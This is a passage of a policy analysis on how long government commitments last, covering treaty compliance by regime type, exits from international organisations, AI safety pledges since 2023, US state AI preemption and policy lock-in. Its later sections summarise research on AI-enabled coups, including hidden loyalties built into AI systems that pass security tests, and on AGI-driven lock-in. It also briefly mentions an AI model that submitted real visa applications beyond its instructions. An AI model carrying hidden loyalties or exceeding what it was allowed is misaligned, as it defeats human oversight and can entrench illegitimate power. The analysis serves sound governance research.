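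Chyzh's result and the alliance result can both be true. A party-based regime may keep its treaties for decades because the same people remain in charge, then abandon several at once when a different group takes over. Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War military alliance it had joined under the Shah, after its 1979 revolution. A foreign government dealing with a party-based regime would then need to know how likely such a takeover is, more than how the regime behaves in an ordinary year.

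China's place in Chyzh's scheme depends on how far Xi Jinping personally dominates the Communist Party, a question raised in the previous section. If the party still restrains him, China should be about as reliable a treaty partner as a democracy. If it does not, China resembles the one type of regime that signs treaties readily but complies poorly.

### Why autocracies sign investment treaties

Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff note in *Cooperative Autocracies* that autocracies sign bilateral investment treaties more often than democracies and seem to comply with them better. In these binding agreements, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and an investor who believes a government has broken that promise can take it to an international tribunal. Up to 2010, the average autocracy had faced fewer than one claim from investors, while the average democracy had faced almost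 three. Belarus and Qatar had faced none, Canada 15 and Mexico 19.

Arias and colleagues argue that autocracies sign investment treaties because their courts are weak and their rulers face few checks. An investor in a democracy already has some protection from its courts, so a treaty adds little. As an invented example, suppose domestic courts would reverse an unfair seizure 80 percent of the time in a democracy and 20 percent of the time in an autocracy, and an international tribunal would do so 90 percent of the time. The treaty raises the investor's protection by 10 percentage points in the democracy and by 70 in the autocracy. An autocrat can therefore attract far more foreign money by signing, without giving up any power to judges at home.

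Research on investment treaties found that signing them was followed by better credit ratings and higher government bond prices, but only in autocracies. It also found that the treaties helped leaders stay in office, and helped autocrats more than democratic leaders. A ruler who stays in power partly because of a treaty has a strong reason to keep it.

The number of claims is a rougher measure of compliance. Arias and colleagues mention that many claims against governments are frivolous. Investors may also be slower to sue a dictator whose permission they need to keep operating. As the previous section described, some dictators have seized foreign businesses outright, especially just after a change of ruler.

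The people an AI safety promise protects have no comparable right to bring a case. No AI agreement so far lets them claim compensation from a government that breaks its promise.

### How often states leave

A state can also abandon its promises by leaving the organisation that administers them. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists 488 exits since 1914. About four-fifths were voluntary withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions imposed by the other members. The list draws mainly on news reports and covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, all founded by treaty and with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

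States withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year. The average state belonged to 68 organisations in 2023, which makes more than 13,000 memberships worldwide. At the historical pace, fewer than one in 3,000 of these would end by withdrawal in a year. The lowest hazard rate in the earlier table of invented examples, 0.2 percent, is several times higher.

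A government can stay in an organisation while ignoring its rules or withholding its dues, so the low exit rate does not mean that members keep their promises. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention that the United States stayed in the World Trade Organization but blocked the appointment of judges to its appeals body. This is an international version of hollowing out, and a list of exits would not include it.

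About half of the states that withdrew from an international organisation later rejoined it. By some calculations, states carried out only about one in ten threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is usually a bargaining move by a government that has failed to get its way through votes, money or diplomacy. For example, in 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, won lower costs for the United States and then cancelled the threat before the waiting period ended.

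States were more likely to leave an international organisation when their policies had moved away from other members' policies, and when their power was declining. A declining state expects a weaker bargaining position later, so it has a reason to press its demands now. Populism, nationalism and the strength of an organisation's enforcement did not consistently predict exits.

When one state left an international organisation, others usually did not follow, but they were more likely to if the departing state was powerful. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries left over the next five years, but the organisation survived. In general, an organisation was more likely to collapse after founding members left, while the departure of an economically powerful state could help it survive because the remaining members agreed more with one another.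 After the United States left the World Health Organization, the remaining members concluded a pandemic treaty that might have been impossible if American negotiators had taken part.

The type of government made less difference than the older literature suggested. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, compared states' memberships in international organizations with their democracy scores from 1816 to 2023. Within each country over time, after adjusting for regional trends, a rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 democracy scale went with about one extra membership, which seems to confirm the view that democracies cooperate more.

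When they repeated the calculation for every 11-year period, the relationship appeared mainly in the years just after the Second World War, when states that were becoming more democratic founded new organisations, and between the mid-1970s and early 1990s, when new democracies joined existing ones. In most other periods, including the years since 2000, a change in a country's democracy score made no difference. If democratic institutions by themselves made states cooperate, the relationship should have appeared in every period.

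Fairley and colleagues also found no consistent link between democracy and leaving organisations, which agrees with von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Fairley and colleagues counted memberships and did not measure compliance, so their work cannot show whether democracies comply better once they join.

### The American withdrawals

Recent US withdrawals seem to contradict the reassuring findings. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered agencies to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The most important is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements rest. None of the 66 deals mainly with AI. The list includes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law,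 but not the Council's AI convention.

The number 66 overstates the change. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), points out that most of the listed entities are not organisations or treaties at all. Many are informal forums, and others are offices within the UN that have no separate membership to give up. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations and only a handful of those are on the list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. It plans to stay in the UN itself and in the World Bank, where its votes carry great weight. (The UN University, which published their analysis, is one of the 66.)

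The memorandum is also an instruction to officials, not a formal withdrawal. Withdrawing from the climate convention requires a year's notice. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Galbraith notes that international law still obliges the United States to pay its regular UN dues, on which it was already far behind.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that withdrawals are not increasing, but their count ends in 2022, so it would not show a change since Trump returned to office. According to the memorandum, the review of further organisations and treaties is continuing.

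The record of American membership in UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, looks very different from the result for democratic alliances:

| Decision | President | Previous president |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 1983 | Reagan, Republican | Carter, Democrat |
| Returned, 2003 | George W. Bush, Republican | Clinton, Democrat |
| Left, 2018 | Trump, Republican | Obama, Democrat |
| Returned, 2023 | Biden, Democrat | Trump, Republican |
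| Announced departure, 2025, effective 31 December 2026 | Trump, Republican | Biden, Democrat |

All five American decisions to leave or rejoin UNESCO came within three years of the White House changing party. Party doesn't fully explain them, because George W. Bush, a Republican, brought the country back in 2003. By then UNESCO had reformed its budget and hiring, and Bush was seeking foreign support for the Iraq war. Still, the pattern resembles the American rule on abortion funding, which has changed each time the White House changed party.

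This may be consistent with the alliance study because that study covered defence pacts, on which the main American parties agreed for most of the twentieth century. NATO, the American-led defence alliance, fits that explanation. Trump repeatedly called it obsolete and unfair, and in 2018 he threatened to leave. Other members then moved faster towards their promise to spend 2 percent of national income on defence, and the United States stayed. Climate and cultural agreements had less support from both parties to begin with, and presidents have dropped them more easily.

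Domestic procedure makes these reversals easier because, in the terms of veto-player theory, joining a treaty takes a president and two-thirds of the Senate, while leaving may take only a president. The Senate consented to the climate convention in 1992, but a president has since ordered withdrawal from it. Galbraith writes that American law has not fully settled whether a president can leave such a treaty without the Senate's approval, though presidents do so in practice.

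A later president could rejoin all the bodies that still exist. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid for rejoining the climate convention, although nobody has tested this. Restoring trust would take longer, because other governments have watched the United States leave and rejoin and will give less weight to its next signature. Galbraith thinks the remedy probably has to start with a less partisan Congress.

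An American AI treaty might therefore last, as NATO has, if both parties supported it. With only one party's support, the United States might leave and rejoin it as administrations changed, as it has with UNESCO. The parties' positions on AI have so far changed too quickly to say which is more likely.

### AI pledges since 2023

Governments have made five prominent international pledges on AI safety since 2023. Several of the leaders who made them have since left office.

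| Pledge | Legally binding? | What later leaders did | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Britain and the United States changed governments and stayed out of the Paris statement | Model testing continued in both |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No | Both host governments had lost power within a year | Unclear |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Yes, once in force | Britain and the United States have not ratified it | None yet |
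| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No | Biden left office two months later | Outsiders cannot observe it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Britain and the United States never signed | Little to measure |

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held in England. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that China and the United States both signed it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments promise only encouragement, which they can hardly fail to give, so the declaration gives other states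 little to enforce.

A more specific statement followed the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that backed joint work on testing new models. China was not among them. This is the part of the summit that later changed what companies and officials did, because Britain and the United States created testing institutes and the next governments in both countries kept them. But cooperation between countries proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, then dropped the request weeks later.

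South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China took part in the discussions.

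Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, made their own voluntary commitments in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

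Elections do not change who runs a company, but both leaders who collected the companies' pledges lost office within a year. Rishi Sunak left six weeks after the Seoul summit in May 2024, and President Yoon Suk Yeol the following April. Neither was in office long enough to check what the companies had done.

It is hard to establish whether the Seoul pledges changed what companies did. Some already had safety policies, and a company that would have tested its models anyway gets a good record of compliance without changing anything.

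The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI that about 60 governments signed, including China, India and France. The United States and Britain refused. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry and that policies for growth should come before safety. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American government reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and inclusivity.

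The British government made the opposite complaint, that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal seriously with national security. Some observers doubted this, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found it hard to see what exactly the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Trump, and Britain signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

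The American refusal was a clear change of policy, since the Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier. The refusal by Britain, which had started the process at Bletchley, is harder to classify. If its stated reason was sincere, Labour was defending the Conservatives' emphasis on security against a weaker text. If it mainly wanted to stay close to Washington, a change of leader in the United States had altered Britain's promises.

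The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the five that can create legal duties, but so far only the EU has ratified it, which is not enough to bring it into force. Three ratifications must come from Council of Europe members, and fifteen of the signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database are members. The United States and Britain signed on the same day in September 2024, under Biden and Keir Starmer, and neither country's later leaders have acted on its signature.

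Even after ratification, the convention leaves each party considerable freedom to decide how to deal with private companies, which build most advanced AI. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine said that it would take "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would meet its obligation on private companies through its AI Act. About six weeks after ratifying the convention, it gave final approval to a delay of the act's rules for high-risk systems. The delay broke no treaty duty, since the convention was not in force, but it shows how a government can change what an international promise requires by amending the domestic law behind it.

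The nuclear statement was narrower than the summit texts. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement, but it was not a treaty and included no inspections or penalties. Biden's party had already lost the presidential election, so the American commitment would pass within weeks to a successor who disliked his AI policies.

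Such a statement could still last, because it asks each leader to keep a power that few leaders would want to hand to a machine. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in these decisions, so it did not have to make any visible change. China's agreement was the more significant step. But nobody outside the two governments can check how either designs its nuclear command systems, and a leader who let AI filter warnings or recommend targets could claim to be keeping the promise. McGillivray and Smith's kind of punishment works worst in cases like this, where neither side can easily detect cheating.

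### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, has proposed a new international agreement. In September 2026 he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global deal on AI. He presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

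- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Other governments could tell whether incident reports arrive and whether independent experts get access. The first guardrail, control over AI, is much harder to verify, and perhaps to achieve. The AI Security Institute said on the same day that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore promise control in good faith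 and still fail to achieve it. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, which might make the promise easier to measure.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. The pandemic treaty could go ahead without the United States because other countries can prepare for disease among themselves. But an AI compact without these two countries, which build most of the leading models, would leave out the developers it most needs to cover. Both are major powers, which have historically broken their alliances more often than other states, and both would have a reason to demand a weaker text in return for staying. The United States has already won changes from other members of the Postal Union and NATO by threatening to leave.

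Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants the international agreement before domestic legislation, so Britain would also be asking other governments for promises that it has not written into its own law. Waiting may help Britain avoid rules that clash with the eventual agreement. It also means that other governments would have no British statute as evidence that the commitment has support beyond the current cabinet.

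Leaders in all three countries could change soon after the G20 reaches a deal. China's Communist Party is due to select its leadership at its next congress in late 2027. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August of that year. The announcement does not specify whether the compact would be a treaty or a political declaration. G20 leaders normally issue declarations, and a later president could abandon one without giving notice. Other governments might find out only when a company stopped reporting incidents or turned an evaluator away.

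## When bad policy becomes hard to undo

The obstacles that protect a good commitment from a hostile successor also protect mistakes. In a democracy, bad policy can become locked in with very little effort. One veto player can keep a testing law far weaker than the others want, as in the earlier worked example. Drift can also lock in bad policy. A company that benefits from SB 53's outdated computing threshold only has to block a bill that would update it.

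### Policies that create their own defenders

In *Policy Persistence*, the economists Coate and Morris (1995) argue that bad policies can last because people spend money adapting to them and then have more to lose if they end. Such policies are often explained by the groups that lobby for them, but lobbying alone doesn't explain why introducing a policy makes it more likely to exist later. If farmers are organised well enough to defend a subsidy, they should have been organised well enough to win it, so they would have it today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

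In an invented example, an AI developer can either hire outside testers and earn 10 a year or build its own certification department. With the department, it earns 15 a year if the law accepts self-certification and 6 if it does not. Switching between the two costs 3 in either direction, and self-certification costs the public 12 a year in extra risk.

Before the law exists, the developer uses outside testers. The law would raise its earnings by 5, but switching would cost 3, so the developer would pay up to 2 in campaign contributions to get the law passed. Once the law is in force and the department exists, repeal would make the developer switch back and earn 7 that year instead of 15, so it would pay up to 8 to keep the law.

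The politician's price also falls once the law is in place. Passing the law causes society a net loss of 10, which is the public's loss of 12 less the developer's gain of 2. Keeping it causes a net loss of only 4, because the developer now gains 8. If the politician will accept two units of harm to society for each unit of campaign money, the price is 5 to pass the law and 2 to keep it. The developer would therefore pay to keep the law but not to pass it.

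Legislators may reject a temporary policy that would help everybody if they expect it to become permanent. A six-month exemption from testing might be sensible in an emergency, but a legislator who doubts it will end has good reason to vote against it. Lobbying can also protect strict rules, because an auditing firm that has hired hundreds of people to inspect AI models will oppose repeal.

This theory depends on the assumption that only the company lobbies. Coate and Morris accept that the harmful policy would not pass if the public could also organise and offer contributions. Freitas-Groff's study of close ballot measures also found no sign that policies built up support over time. AI rules may fit the theory better than most state laws, because a few rich companies bear the costs of adapting to them.

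Lock-in can happen without a lobby. Coate and Morris describe an explanation by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik that relies only on uncertainty. Suppose 100 small companies vote on mandatory testing. Forty know they would gain one unit each. The other 60 know only that 20 of them would gain one unit and 40 would lose one, so each expects to lose a third of a unit on average. The proposal fails by 60 votes to 40. If testing had already been in force, 60 companies would have known they were better off and voted to keep it.

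### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest current dispute about lock-in in AI policy is over preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. States have written most of the binding American rules on advanced AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a 2026 Illinois law that also requires outside audits.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a pause on them by 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December.

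Trump then acted alone. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December, relies on pressure. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list were to lose some of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce theirs. The president's advisers were to draft a statute preempting state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

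The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The pressure had mixed results. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator. Illinois passed its law despite the pressure. Trump's order had singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and five months later the state's legislature replaced it with a milder one. But businesses had opposed the law since well before the order, so the order may have made little difference.

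Meanwhile, members of Congress and the White House proposed several versions of a national standard:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Overrides those on AI development; states keep general consumer and child protection laws |
| June | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Overrides those on AI development for three years |
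| July | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Similar duties that vary with the size of the developer | Sets uniform national standards |
| September | Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the March framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that both also backed the July bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers the September draft. None of the four has become law.

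### What a national standard would fix in place

Trump argued in the December order that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The March framework added that AI development is interstate by nature and affects foreign policy and national security. These are reasons to have one national rule, but they do not settle how strict it should be. A ban on state laws with nothing in their place would also be uniform, and the pause that the Senate rejected in 2025 came close to that.

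Bullock (2026), a specialist in AI safety, opposes the June draft as written but makes a better argument for federal law in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock thinks that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise complex audits. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the law describes good auditing only in general terms, so auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements. California's law has a similar weakness, since a company can comply by publishing a safety plan with very little in it. Bullock gives Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

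The June draft would also write CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law with $100 million a year. No statute protects the centre now, so this would make a useful commitment more durable.

Bullock counters that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The existing state laws were meant as a first step, and the three-year override would also block the stronger ones that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Bullock fears "locking in" a framework that is good for 2026 but inadequate for later models.

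Rules are more likely to be strengthened when more legislatures have the power to do it. If each of ten states had an independent 10 percent chance of strengthening its rules in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 percent. Under federal preemption, only Congress could strengthen them. One large state can also influence the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California. Supporters of preemption object to this influence because voters in other states have no say in California's law.

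It is also unclear how many state laws the draft would override. It covers laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase courts have not interpreted. Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does as well as what it says. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could override a state law on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock would accept a narrower override, in which federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits replaced state rules on the same subjects.

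The three-year limit reduces the danger, because states could legislate again if Congress did nothing. But by the time the limit expired, developers would have organised their work around one national standard. According to Coate and Morris's theory, they would pay more to extend the override than they paid to get it.

Preemption could also make a strong standard hard to undo. If Congress created a power to block unsafe models, a later majority that disliked it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. But an administration that opposed the standard could still weaken it by neglecting the audits, which need staff, detailed rules and a commerce secretary who wants them. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Courts could still strike down state laws without any action by federal regulators, so developers would have less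 supervision than they have now.

The lack of a federal standard can also become hard to undo. From January 2027, Democrats in Congress can block a weak standard and Trump can veto a strong one. If neither side gives way, the current mixture of state laws and improvised federal controls will continue for at least two more years, although almost nobody involved thinks it is best.

### Mistakes that nobody can vote out

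A ruler who is the only veto player faces no deadlock and can correct a mistake at any time, but first has to learn of it and admit it. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced Chinese farmers into huge communes. Local officials inflated their harvest figures because reporting poor harvests was dangerous. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao in 1959, and Mao dismissed him. The campaign continued into the following year, and tens of millions of people died in the famine it caused.

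Elections can remove a leader who will not admit that their policy failed. They also bring in rivals who gain from finding their predecessor's mistakes. Under entrenched rule, no such rival takes office. Officials in charge of a ruler's favourite AI project would have the same reason to hide a failed safety test as Mao's officials had to hide a failed harvest.

A ruler's death can have a similar effect to an election, and researchers have used unexpected deaths to measure how much leaders matter. Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They set aside the 28 who were assassinated, because changes in the country may have prompted the killings. The other 77 died of illness or in accidents, and they had usable economic data for 57 of these.

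For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Because growth in many countries is erratic anyway, they also made the same comparison at other dates in the same country. If leaders made no difference, the changes around the deaths should have been no larger than those at other dates.

The variance of changes in economic growth around a leader's death was 31 percent above its normal level. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make an economy about 16 percent larger after a decade. As a check, they moved the dates back five or six years, to times when no leader had died, and found nothing unusual.

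The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found a strong effect where there were no political parties or no legislature, and none where there were parties. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. These comparisons rest on few deaths, so the finding about parties in particular is only suggestive.

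China and Mozambique had some of the largest changes in economic growth. Chinese growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew 2.4 percent a year after his death in 1986. Both countries were one-party states, so one-party rule did not prevent a sharp change of course.

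Despite such examples, the average change in growth after an autocrat's death was only 0.4 points. Some deaths ended bad policies and others ended good ones. The deaths show that policy under these rulers depended heavily on one person, but a foreign government could not have assumed that the next ruler would be better.

Good and bad rulers are hard to identify even in hindsight. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. Some autocracies grow more slowly, mainly personalist regimes according to the evidence described earlier. This is a separate problem from the swings in growth between leaders that Jones and Olken measured, though personalist regimes may have both slower growth and larger swings.

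Mistakes in AI safety may be harder to notice than mistakes in economic policy. People notice a shrinking economy when they buy food, but a government can skip safety tests for years before anything goes wrong. Even a successor who wanted to correct earlier mistakes might not know which ones mattered.

### Inheriting the government's AI

The evidence so far comes from governments that worked through human officials. AI could change how long bad rule lasts by changing how governments carry out decisions. The most detailed account of how this might happen in a democracy is Peterson's theoretical model, introduced earlier, in which an autocrat inherits a government's AI review system.

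The autocrat can abuse the system openly, by breaking the rules, or quietly, by revising decisions until they pass review. Standardising the review makes open abuse harder but quiet abuse easier, because a trick that gets a decision through one review will also work in others.

The chance that quiet abuse succeeds is 1 − e^−μ, where μ measures how exposed the system is. In the simplest version,

μ = μ₀ + η × *x* × *s*

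Here *x* is the share of government work that the system handles and *s* is how standardised the review is, both between 0 and 1. μ₀ is the exposure without the system, and η is how easily insiders can exploit the system. Because *x* and *s* are multiplied together, standardising the review adds little danger when the system handles a small share of the work, but a lot when it handles a large share.

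The table gives the chance that an autocrat succeeds by either method after taking office. It uses invented values, with μ₀ at 0.05 and η at 1.

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Either succeeds, AI handles 10% of work | Either succeeds, AI handles 50% of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 17% | 42% |

In the small system, more standardisation always helps, though each increase helps less than the last. In the large system, it helps at first and then makes things worse, because little open abuse is left to prevent.

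Peterson then asks whether later governments would repair the damage. Suppose a budget crisis pushes a welfare agency to move half its decisions to AI within a year. After the crisis, a democratic government may see the danger and want to reduce it. But staff have learned the new system and other offices depend on it, so each further repair costs more and achieves less. Even though everyone involved means well, the government stops partway and is locked into a riskier system than the one it would have built without the crisis.

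The model suggests three safeguards. Agencies can limit how many versions of a decision an official may submit, separate the people who run the review from those who carry out the decisions, and let courts or appeal bodies reverse wrongful decisions quickly. The risk comes from criteria that insiders can learn and reuse, and records that help outsiders check decisions reduce it.

Clearer rules leave fewer grey areas to exploit, and Peterson accepts that the danger disappears if standardisation shrinks those areas quickly enough. Nobody can tell from the model which effect is stronger in a real agency. Peterson suggests testing the prediction that, after a change of government, agencies that rely more on automated decisions will have more disputed decisions that still pass review.

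### Ruling with fewer people

In a traditional bureaucracy, officials asked to persecute opponents can refuse, leak the order or delay it, and so can soldiers. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Several researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by letting rulers depend on far fewer people.

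In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group might seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that one person. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government later buys, such as military robots that pass every security test. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else.

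*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no rival was strong enough to overthrow it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. Past regimes have changed partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. With AGI, a ruler's goals could be stored as digital data, which computers can copy exactly and check for errors. AI systems built to pursue those goals could enforce them after the ruler's death, and identical copies could replace those systems. The paper claims that this would be technically possible, but does not predict that it will happen.

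If a ruler's officials were copies of an AI system trained to carry out his wishes, deaths of leaders like those Jones and Olken studied might no longer change policy. China could abandon Mao's farm policy after he died in 1976 because his successors were free to disagree with him, which AI officials of this kind would not have been.

These arguments are forecasts. No government is known to have replaced its army or police with AI, and there are several reasons to doubt that one could do so soon. The first is that AI depends on people to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines, so a ruler who dismisses 100,000 soldiers may end up depending on a few thousand engineers. Those engineers could refuse orders as the soldiers could, although a small group is easier to watch and to pay well. This protection would also weaken if AI became able to do the engineers' work.

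A ruler also has to trust the AI. A dictator would take a serious risk by using AI guards that might stray from their instructions, like the Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications. But researchers are trying to make AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, and if they succeed, a ruler could use the same methods to make AI systems loyal. Technical progress on AI safety could make entrenched rule easier unless laws also limit whose instructions the systems may follow.

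Opponents of a coup would have AI as well. Several American and Chinese companies build leading models, so any one group would struggle to stay far ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to preserve this balance, and recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Peterson cautions that attacks that work on one company's model sometimes work on others. Some safety measures could also upset the balance, since a government with the power to block unsafe models could use that power to keep the strongest ones for itself.

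The claim that a regime could last for millions of years depends on reliable AI, a ruler who wants such a thing, and victory over every foreign rival. Less advanced AI could still prolong bad rule. The kind of office Peterson describes could run on existing language models, and it would not need to replace every official. A ruler who needs the cooperation of 5,000 officials instead of 50,000 has fewer people who might refuse.

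## Devices that make a commitment last

Politicians who expect their successors to disagree with them can try to make a commitment harder to undo by writing it into law, giving it to an agency that ministers do not control, or giving other people a reason to defend it. All of these devices depend on outside help. For example, courts have to apply the law, and governments have to give inspectors access.

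### Statutes with support from several parties

A statute makes reversal harder because opponents have to pass another one. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied 423 American agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, nearly the same set as in his earlier study. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years than those created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive 50 years. He adjusted for each agency's size and type of work, and for whether the parties shared power when it began. He had no measure of an agency's popularity, so, as noted earlier, wider support may explain some of the difference.

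Lewis also noted a problem with the usual explanation, which is that an election that removes the politicians who passed a law may bring in enough opponents to repeal it. He argues that agencies shielded from the president last partly because they stay close to what the middle members of Congress want, which changes more slowly than what presidents want. He assumed this closeness because nobody had measured it. On this view, a law that several parties voted for lasts because some of its supporters are in power whoever wins. South Korea's AI act passed with 260 of 264 votes, so it had that advantage when the presidency changed hands.

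Statutes offer less protection in two-party parliamentary systems. Lewis cites the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who think governments in such systems protect a policy better by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the recipients.

Gaikwad and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina, draw a stronger conclusion, that an instrument's form decides how long a protection lasts. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 documents from 19 states, but this conclusion rests on public records from elsewhere. Their cases support it only in part:

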